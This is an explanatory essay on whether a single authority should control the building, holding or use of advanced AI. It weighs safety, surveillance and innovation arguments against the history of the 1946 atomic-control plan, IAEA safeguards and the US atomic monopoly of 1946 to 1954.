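# Should One Authority Control Access to Advanced AI? The Arguments and the Evidence

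## What exclusive control means and what each side claims

Exclusive control of advanced AI means that only one body has the legal right to develop the most capable AI systems, to hold them, or to decide who may use them. That body could be a national government, an international agency or a single licensed project. In this debate, advanced AI means general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best current systems, including any that reach or surpass human level. People who favour a single authority mostly expect such systems to be dangerous if many groups have them. Critics expect the authority to slow science and the economy and to bring surveillance. The idea predates advanced AI. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the world's atomic energy industry.

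### Three powers in one phrase

"Single authority" runs together three powers that can come apart.

One form of exclusive control is the sole right to build advanced AI. Nobody else may train a model above some level of capability, which in practice means above some amount of compute (computing power, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). A second form is sole possession of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, so custody still matters after training ends. A third form is the sole right to decide who may send requests to the model, for what purposes and on what terms.

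A government could let many firms build advanced AI models but require them to keep the weights in one secure facility. An authority could be the only builder, keep the weights, and sell access to almost anyone through a controlled service (structured access). Or private firms could build and hold the models while a ministry decides which customers or countries they may serve. These arrangements have very different drawbacks, but people often treat them as one thing in public debate.

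Exclusive control differs from ordinary licensing, in which a regulator of banks or aircraft makers admits every applicant who meets its conditions, so rivals keep competing. It also differs from central rule-making. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses "centralisation" to mean the governance of an issue under a single umbrella body. Its example is the World Trade Organization, which makes trade rules but does not ship goods itself. A company that withholds its own model controls that model's weights and use, but it does not have exclusive control either, because it cannot stop a competitor from building an equal model.

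### The argument for one holder

The argument for exclusive control is that a sufficiently advanced model might help a handful of people design a pathogen or disable a power grid. Whether wider access increases that risk depends on whether defence keeps up. If the same model lets thousands of hospitals and network engineers find weaknesses faster than attackers do, spreading it could lower the risk. The argument would then hold for some capabilities but not others.

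Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, through malice, theft or error, and that these chances are independent. With *n* holders, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for one holder, about 10 per cent for ten and about 40 per cent for fifty. A single holder with a 9 per cent yearly chance of disaster would therefore still be slightly safer than ten holders with a 1 per cent chance each.

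However, this calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that the chance per holder is fixed. Fifty holders running similar models would share the same flaws, so their accidents would tend to happen together, and the true figure would be lower. The chance per holder may also depend on the number of holders, because rivals can push each other to rush or catch each other's mistakes.

The last premise is that competition makes developers rush. A developer with competitors close behind loses a month of its lead for every month it spends testing, while a developer without competitors can pause to test. A national monopoly still has foreign rivals, so this premise supports a worldwide authority much better than a national one. Even a sole holder might not go slowly, since a government that wants the system for its army may choose not to. A body without rivals could also abuse its position,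 which is the main objection to a single Western project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do).

### The surveillance objection

Exclusive control requires verification, meaning inspection or technical monitoring to confirm that parties obey a rule. What inspectors look for depends on whether the rule covers building, possessing or using advanced AI. To check who is building it, they have to find large computing clusters, which are conspicuous as long as frontier training needs them but will be less so if the cost of training keeps falling. To check who possesses it, they have to look for copied model files. Checking use is the most intrusive, because it requires records of who asked the model for what.

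Defenders can answer part of this by arguing that exclusive control might need less monitoring than strict licensing does. Under licensing, inspectors must look inside each firm and judge whether its training runs are safe. If only one body may build advanced AI, any other large training run is illegal, so inspectors need only detect it. This argument seems right for building advanced AI but much weaker for possessing and using it.

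### How control could slow science and the economy

The other two objections, slower science and a slower economy, rest on the same mechanism, which involves three losses. Loss of use means people who would have used the technology cannot. Loss of disclosure means they do not learn how it works. Loss of competition means nobody else tries a different design or a lower price.

The classic argument about lost use comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which attacked the central planning of whole economies. Hayek argued that no amount of calculation can solve the planner's problem, because the facts a good plan needs are scattered among separate people. Much of this is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, or a manager who knows of an idle machine.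 Such knowledge is lost when it is converted into statistics, so nobody can send it to a central board in usable form. In Hayek's account, prices coordinate people's decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why it is scarce.

Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may well command the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Applied to AI, his argument is therefore much stronger against some of the three powers than others. The knowledge needed to build a frontier model is largely scientific, and a few hundred specialists may hold most of it, but the people who know what the model is good for include nurses, freight dispatchers and materials chemists. An authority that builds alone but sells access freely loses little of what Hayek cared about, while one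 that approves each use takes on nearly all of the planner's problem.

AI may itself weaken the argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers. While the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, local ownership produces more, as Hayek would expect. AI turns some of that knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Central ownership then produces more whenever λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value a manager could realise alone. With α at one half, joint direction has to multiply the value by more than 2.5. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can win below that level too.)

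Headquarters can also process only a limited amount of information. If it can handle the affairs of only *K* of its *N* managers, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With ten managers and α at one half, λ must exceed about 3.2 if headquarters can handle five managers, but only about 1.6 if it can handle all ten. AI raises *K*, which lowers this threshold. Mrs Fields Cookies is one of their early examples. In the 1980s its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

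This is a serious reply to Hayek on how to run a firm, but it applies less well to a safety authority. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the gain comes from headquarters coordinating the shops, and an authority that refuses a hospital access to an AI model isn't coordinating anything. They also allow that local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, which fairly describes AI at present.

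For science, the central idea is cumulative innovation. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that almost every advance in high technology builds on an earlier one, which creates a trade-off between rewarding the first inventor and leaving later inventors free to build on the work. Economists call the later work follow-on innovation and often measure it by counting the patents or papers that cite the original. If one body controls the original, the damage includes every improvement that outsiders would have made and the further improvements that would have built on those.

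Patents show that the public can lose the use of an invention without losing its disclosure. Gallini, an economist of patents, explains that strong patents may discourage follow-on inventions that risk infringing them, but they also lead owners to disclose inventions they would otherwise keep secret. A patent restricts use for a time and secures disclosure, whereas a secrecy order prevents both. An AI laboratory can also allow one without the other, either by publishing its method while keeping its weights private or by offering structured access to a model without disclosing its method.

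A patent owner also has a reason to license. If an outsider's improvement is worth more than it costs the owner, the two can agree on a price that benefits both. Patents therefore hold back follow-on work mostly when bargaining fails, either because the two disagree about the value or because the outsider needs licences from too many owners at once. An authority set up for safety refuses access on purpose, so better bargaining would not change its decision. Its effect on follow-on work could therefore be larger than any effect economists have found for patents.

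Lost competition is the hardest of the three to see, because it consists of things nobody tried. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, points to the Soviet Union, which grew fast at first but stagnated when it couldn't adapt to new technological frontiers. Frey has the same worry about a few big technology companies, so the objection applies to private control as well as government control. Cihon and colleagues describe a related weakness in central institutions, which they call brittleness. If a single body fails or lobbyists capture it, the whole system fails, whereas a patchwork of bodies fails only if all of them fail together. Similarly, if the only research project chooses the wrong design, there are no other projects whose results could reveal the mistake.

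### The dispute in 2026

Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing) in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), an essay for the free-market R Street Institute. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders, who argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective intelligence, and reported talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about government stakes.

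Most of the essay concerns lost competition. Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials choosing which firms to support would have missed some of today's leading AI firms, which were unknown a few years ago. He expects politics to drive those officials' decisions. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help. Thierer also fears for speech, because a government with a stake in a model can influence what the model writes. The administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

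The airline example is good evidence about regulatory capture but weaker evidence about exclusive control, because the board regulated many carriers and owned none. Thierer offers little response to the other side's most important premise, that a few people could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, beyond a preference for broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) starts from that premise in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published on 30 October. The column calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. It cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan, and on 2 November Ackerman published a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which said the owners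 should get nothing. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put national-security orders ahead of civilian ones.

The law may not stretch that far. An earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, sets out the obstacles. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. The essay grants that outright nationalisation may be out of reach under the act, and proposes instead to wait until AI companies need rescuing and then dictate contract terms close to confiscation. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also tie public ownership to financial trouble, though they argue from democratic values more than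 from danger. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

Ackerman calls the matter a question of sovereignty, which is a claim about who should hold AI rather than how many should. A state that owned five laboratories could still let them compete with one another. Public ownership, whether of half the shares or all of them, does not give a state exclusive control unless a law also bars new developers.

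### Measuring what control costs

Ten cases bear on these claims, most of them on only one or two.

| Case | What it can test |
|---|---|
| The 1946 plan for atomic energy | Whether ownership by one body is easier to enforce than inspection of many |
| The US nuclear monopoly, 1946 to 1954 | Loss of use and loss of competition |
| Secret patents in the Second World War | Loss of disclosure |
| The Bell telephone monopoly | Loss of competition, and loss of use while its patents stayed closed |
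| Restricted access to dangerous pathogens | Loss of use in research |
| AI services cut off in Italy (2023) and the United States (2026) | Loss of use in everyday work |
| Frontier models withheld in 2026 | Loss of use, set against the danger avoided |
| One international AI project with tracking chips | The surveillance needed to police building |
| Bostrom's universal monitoring | The cost of surveillance itself |
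| A single Western AGI project | Whether one holder would go slowly, and the danger of concentrated power |

Comparing outcomes before and after a restriction does not show the size of the loss it caused, because other things change over the same years. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted one. In the simplest case, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) notes, this takes only four averages and some subtraction. For example, if a government restricted one of two similar research fields, the method would compare the changes in the number of papers each field published per year.

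| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Open field | 80 | 96 | +16 |

The restricted field lost 10 papers while the open field gained 16 over the same period. If the restricted field would also have gained 16 without the restriction, it would have reached 116. The estimated effect is therefore −10 − 16 = −26 papers, or about 22 per cent of what the field would have produced.

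The estimate depends on that "if". *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses its usual name, the parallel trends assumption, which means that both groups would have changed alike without the policy. Nobody can observe this directly, and "alike" could mean by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. The open field grew by 16 papers, or 20 per cent. If the restricted field had also grown by 20 per cent, it would have reached 120 papers, and the loss would be 30 rather than 26.

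Governments also tend to restrict a field because its research is speeding up. Without the restriction, such a field would have grown faster than its neighbour, so the estimate is too small. Researchers who move to the open field make the estimate too large. Suppose 6 of the open field's 16 extra papers came from researchers who moved there because of the restriction. Ordinary growth was then only 10 papers, and the restricted field lost 20 papers rather than 26. Science as a whole lost 14, since 6 of those 20 were published in the open field.

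In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health loosened restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice through agreements that cut the cost to academics of obtaining them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on those mice with research that built on engineered mice outside the agreements. Follow-on research on the covered mice rose significantly, and new researchers entered the field. Scientific papers had already described the mice, so the agreements hardly changed disclosure, and the result mostly reflects the effect of restricting use. Murray and colleagues attribute the increase largely to more varied lines of research, a gain that counting papers alone would have missed.

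## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

Seven months after Hiroshima, a group of American officials, scientists and businessmen completed a plan for international ownership of dangerous atomic work. The United Nations had just created a commission to negotiate atomic control, and the United States needed a negotiating position. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, worked on the question with technical advice from a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

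The 1946 plan contains an early and detailed version of the argument that a sole owner needs less policing than many licensed ones. Nobody created the international body it described. Countries kept their own reactors and enrichment plants and let inspectors in, an arrangement close to the one the plan's consultants had judged hopeless. The decades since are therefore a test of the consultants' view of inspection, but provide much less evidence about international ownership.

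### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The obvious plan in 1946, and the one the consultants started from too, was for countries to renounce the bomb, keep their atomic industries and accept international inspectors. Its weakness was that a civilian atomic industry carries out many of the same steps as a military one. A reactor that runs on uranium also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium (raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily) can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. An inspector who finds such a plant has to work out what its owners mean to do with the product.

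Every stage from the mine to the weapon would need some control, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. Inspectors would also have to understand each plant as well as its operators did, even as methods kept changing. They could hardly search for a device whose principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

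The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave even more weight to the friction that inspectors would cause. It gave an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists and many technologists worked, "probably including students". Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and each visit would amount to a foreign official questioning the host country's good faith.

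National rivalry was behind all this. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and its own lawful plants would give it most of the means. The consultants concluded unanimously that an agreement resting on inspection alone offered no prospect of security. They still considered inspection vital, but looked for an arrangement that would require less of it.

### Why an owner would recognise violations sooner

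The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, run the reactors and separation plants that could produce material for a bomb, and carry out research on atomic explosives. No one else could legally do any of these things.

Under the 1946 plan, inspectors would only have to find a forbidden activity, without judging its purpose. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a uranium mine opened by anyone other than the international authority a "red light", because other countries would not need to wait for evidence about where the ore was going. The same holds for a reactor that makes plutonium. Recent proposals for a single international AI project borrow this reasoning.

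An invented example illustrates how much the rule could matter. Suppose that one of fifty countries secretly wants a bomb. If countries may run their own enrichment plants, that country will have one, and perhaps ten peaceful countries will too. A newly discovered plant then has about a one in eleven chance of belonging to the bomb-seeker. If only the authority may enrich uranium, the bomb-seeker still builds a plant, but peaceful countries have little reason to build one illegally. If each of the forty-nine has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, they will have about half a plant between them on average. A newly discovered illegal plant then has about a two in three chance of belonging to the bomb-seeker.

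Under international ownership, finding a secret plant is much stronger evidence of a violation, but ownership does less to help anyone find the plant. For detection, the consultants relied mainly on scale, because they thought a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too large, and involve too many unusual activities, to hide.

Ownership would also have practical advantages, according to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The authority could choose isotope-separation methods that were easy to audit, and could leave a deposit in the ground if it was too hard to monitor. Its engineers would visit the reactors it licensed to others, mostly to give technical advice, and would see what was going on there. Because they also did research, they would know what a new evasion might look like.

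The consultants narrowed the power to search private premises but did not remove it. Their plan called for large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If the authority suspected a plant or laboratory that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country to admit inspectors.

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that a United Nations guard would offer little more than token protection if a country tried to seize the authority's plants. One of its six tests for any plan was that, if the plan collapsed, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. They estimated that a country would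 need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war.

The plan therefore differs from a monopoly in one place. A single authority would legally own the physical means of making bombs, but they would be located in several rival countries. If the authority failed, peace would depend on those countries deterring one another.

### The work left open to others

The consultants did not want the authority to control everything. They wrote in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a complete international monopoly "would be hard to live under". People would resent its restrictions and might stop supporting the security goals behind it. It would also cause, to a lesser degree, the irritation, suspicion and deceit that the consultants expected from inspection. They also warned of "bureaucratic inbreeding and over-centralization" among the authority's own staff.

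The 1946 plan proposed dividing atomic work into dangerous and safe activities and leaving the safe ones open to competition. It classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle changes. Those problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon.

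| Reserved for the authority | Open to countries, companies and universities |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors that produce too little bomb material to matter |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Power reactors that burn denatured fuel, with some supervision |
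| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Denatured fuel contains added material that is hard to remove. The consultants believed it would work almost as well in a reactor but would be useless in a bomb by any method then known. A country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. The authority would own the fuel and lease it out, which would give its staff a right to visit.

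The safe part of the industry depended on the dangerous part, because the authority's plants had to make the fuel. Those plants would also generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the open reactors, so the monopoly would produce about half of all atomic power and competitors the rest.

This plan would restrict use of the technology much less than a total monopoly would. Hospitals, universities and power companies could all work with atomic energy, and competition would be lost mostly in mining, enrichment and weapons research. The consultants also wanted outside experts to know about the dangerous work and take part in it, which would limit secrecy. The plan's success would then depend almost entirely on correctly distinguishing safe activities from dangerous ones.

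The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that this line "will not stay fixed" and could move in either direction. This was one reason the authority would have to do its own research, even on explosives. Its scientists would need to be the first to know about any new route to a bomb.

Denatured plutonium later became an example of their point. The consultants thought that making a bomb from it would require a major scientific effort, if it was possible at all. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb containing plutonium that its government classed as reactor-grade, meaning plutonium with a large share of the unwanted isotopes. Some reactors on the safe list would have needed to be reassessed. Denaturing has worked better for uranium, and most power reactors today run on uranium enriched far below the level a bomb needs.

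Moving an activity from the safe list to the dangerous one might mean taking a reactor from a country that had come to depend on it, though almost everybody would welcome a move in the other direction. The consultants asked how the authority could take such work away from nations, but offered little beyond their belief that the problem was manageable. They also left open which changes would need the approval of individual nations, which could go to the Security Council and which the authority could make alone. Because the field was changing fast, disputes over these changes would be some of the authority's most frequent and bitter.

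### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

When the American government published the plan as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Secretary of State wrote in the foreword that it was a basis for discussion, not a statement of policy. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States at the UN commission. Baruch presented a revised version, soon known as the Baruch Plan, on 14 June 1946.

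Baruch's plan kept the international authority and its control of dangerous work, though he spoke of "dominion" over uranium and thorium where the consultants had wanted ownership or leases. The bigger change was in enforcement. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other countries time to decide on a response. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their power to veto it. The plan would introduce control in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

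Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing bombs within three months after the treaty took effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The commission would work out methods of control separately, and the veto would stay.

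Wu divides the dispute into three issues: the form of control, the stages of the transition, and enforcement. The stages were especially hard to negotiate because either order required one side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign geologists and engineers while only the United States had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet government also regarded secrecy about its territory as a defence, and it valued the veto because the majority in the Security Council was usually hostile.

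Neither side conceded much. In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test. Meanwhile, Congress had given the US government a domestic monopoly on the technology.

Wu faults the United States for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. That seems fair, but a more accommodating negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Soviets objected to international ownership itself. Dropping the demand about the veto would not have resolved that objection or settled which side had to trust the other first.

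### What countries built instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members may still build reactors and even enrichment plants if they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Under the standard agreement, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities (IAEA, 2024).

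Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors check the accounts against measurements, samples, seals and camera footage. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

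These safeguards cost surprisingly little. In 2023 the IAEA safeguarded 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations with 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in extra contributions. That is about €139,000 per site, or between 2 and 3 euro cents for each person on Earth. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets.

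The consultants' staffing estimate looks far too high compared with the IAEA's staffing. They expected one diffusion plant to need 300 inspectors, who would have worked 66,000 days a year at 220 days each. The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors for the whole world, and they spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. Cameras, seals and better instruments explain part of the difference. The IAEA's task is also more modest, since most safeguarded sites are much simpler than a 1940s diffusion plant and the agency does not police the nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

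Iraq exposed the largest gap in this system. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the declared material appeared to be in order. During the 1980s Iraq also ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them sweeping powers to search the country. They found calutrons, which separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and many Western experts considered them obsolete.

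The Iraqi case supports the consultants' view that inspectors who look only where a government invites them can miss what matters. It also weakens their argument for international ownership, which assumed that nobody could hide so large an effort. A secret enrichment plant already violated Iraq's safeguards agreement, so making all national enrichment illegal would not by itself have revealed the calutrons. The authority's geologists and engineers might have noticed something, though this is speculation.

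The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work as well as checking declared material. States that join must also report on uranium mines, factories that make certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research even when it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.

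The protocol has closed only part of the gap. By the IAEA's count for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 92 other states, it could vouch only for declared material, the kind of assurance that had proved insufficient in Iraq. These were 61 states with a protocol, where its search for undeclared activity was unfinished, and 31 without one.

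Ownership would have made more difference in Iran, because under the 1946 plan Iran would have violated the rules just by building an enrichment plant. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building one at Natanz. Iran replied that its fuel was for power stations and that its agreement did not yet require it to declare the plant, because it had not brought in any nuclear material. Governments have argued about Iran's intentions ever since.

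Iran also shows how much inspection depends on access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported on 13 November 2026 that the agency had been unable to enter key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. An international owner would have faced the same problem if Iran had expelled its staff, and it would also have been shut out of its own plants.

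Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states and about 12,187 warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of these states as nuclear powers, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea did join, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection worked in that case, but other countries could not agree on an effective response, the problem Baruch had tried to solve.

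The result is a failure by the consultants' own standard, a world without national atomic arsenals. But non-proliferation has gone much better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Safeguards deserve only part of the credit, since American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also persuaded countries not to build the bomb. Still, the claim that inspection offered no prospect of security was too strong.

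### How far nuclear inspection reaches into daily life

Most people will never meet a nuclear inspector. The agency's cameras monitor fuel ponds and storage rooms, and its inspectors deal mostly with plant managers and government officials. Even the Additional Protocol mainly extends oversight to laboratories, mines and equipment makers. The burden on these organizations is real, especially where they have commercial secrets, but inspectors do not read private letters or follow citizens around.

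Inspectors can follow nuclear material and leave almost everybody alone, partly because of physics. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Both give off radiation and are very hard to make without large or specialised equipment. This approach would not work for a dangerous technology that people could copy or build from ordinary parts.

The agency's small budget also excludes much of the work of preventing proliferation. Intelligence services, partly by spying on people, did much to expose the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya and others. Customs officers inspect exports that could have a military use. The consultants were also partly right to worry about students, although national governments do the checking. Since 2007 Britain has required many foreign postgraduates in subjects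 such as nuclear physics to get security approval before starting their courses.

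## The United States government's monopoly of nuclear technology, 1946 to 1954

While its diplomats argued for international ownership of nuclear technology at the United Nations, the United States adopted a version of it at home. President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, and in January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the laboratories and factories that had built the bomb. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants behind the international plan. Until Congress relaxed the law in 1954, the commission had about as much exclusive control over a new technology as any democracy has ever given one body.

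### What Congress reserved for the commission

The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. A company that lawfully made some during its own research received compensation and could sometimes hold the material in its laboratory. The commission also owned every plant that could make such material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone else who ran such a plant risked five years in prison, and a jury could recommend death for someone who did it to injure the United States.

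These rules made a private nuclear power station impossible. Since uranium reactors also make plutonium, the law counted them as production plants, which only the commission could own. Other commercial uses of atomic energy needed a licence. Before issuing one, the commission had to send Congress a report on the likely social, economic and international effects of that use, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. In May 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission still thought it was too early for such a report on nuclear power, according to its *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs, January-June 1953* (1953).

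Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and compensated the owners of existing ones. Patents on other nuclear inventions survived, but owners could not enforce them against researchers, and the commission could make them license an invention for a reasonable royalty. This part of the law was fairly favorable to follow-on innovation, because patent owners could no longer refuse to let others use their inventions. Later inventors had more trouble getting fissionable material and information than they had with patents.

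The law imposed secrecy on what it called "restricted data", which meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that it was safe to publish. Wartime secrecy orders had applied to individual patent applications, but this definition covered whole subjects, so a physicist's own calculation could be secret as soon as it was written. The act also barred the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

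Mining stayed mostly in private hands, although the international plan would have given every uranium mine to its authority. The requirement for a licence to transfer ore applied only after the ore had left the ground. The Atomic Energy Commission believed that competing private companies would be best at finding new deposits, which is close to Hayek's argument about scattered local knowledge. By the time of its *Fourth Semiannual Report* (1948), the commission was offering guaranteed prices and a $10,000 bonus for high-grade ore from new domestic deposits.

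### Private companies inside a public monopoly

Private organisations did most of the commission's work. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) explains that the commission ran none of its major production or research programmes directly. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By early 1948, more than 3,000 contractors, subcontractors and suppliers were taking part. But they all ultimately worked for the commission, and none could build a power reactor for itself.

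Before 1954, companies acting on their own initiative mostly conducted studies. Four groups of chemical, engineering and power companies examined whether private industry could build power reactors, and a fifth group later did the same. The group led by Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison, which had grown to 27 companies, planned to spend a little over $1 million in 1953. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), the commission was then completing a three-year, $3 billion expansion of its own plants. North Carolina State College built its own small research reactor, which started up in 1953, but the law had always allowed that.

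In its *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948), the Atomic Energy Commission itself announced a policy to "move away from the present Government monopoly" as fast as national security allowed. In May 1953 it proposed that Congress let outsiders own power reactors, buy or lease fissionable material, and have more liberal patent rights.

Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. It let companies own reactors under licence and see more of the technical data, and it let the government share nuclear technology with other countries. The government kept ownership of nuclear materials, as Time's *What It Proposes* had reported it would under the bill, and companies could not own reactor fuel until 1964.

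The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. The new law had little to do with this, because the commission owned the reactor and had chosen the project in 1953. The first large plant built with private money, Dresden in Illinois, started supplying power in 1960.

### Why American nuclear power came late

| Country | First nuclear power station | First supplied the grid | Approximate initial output |
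|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Obninsk | June 1954 | 5 megawatts |
| Britain | Calder Hall | August 1956 | 40 megawatts per reactor |
| United States | Shippingport | December 1957 | 60 megawatts |

The American station came three and a half years after the Soviet one, but all three countries had state monopolies, and no country had a free private nuclear industry for comparison. The order also depends on what counts as a power station. Obninsk was tiny, and Calder Hall mainly made plutonium for British bombs. If experiments count, the Americans were first, because a reactor in Idaho generated a small amount of electricity in December 1951.

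According to a history published by the Idaho National Laboratory, on whose site that reactor stood, the 1946 act's secrecy and its ban on private fuel discouraged private enterprise. They surely did, but it is harder to say how much sooner private enterprise would have produced anything useful without them.

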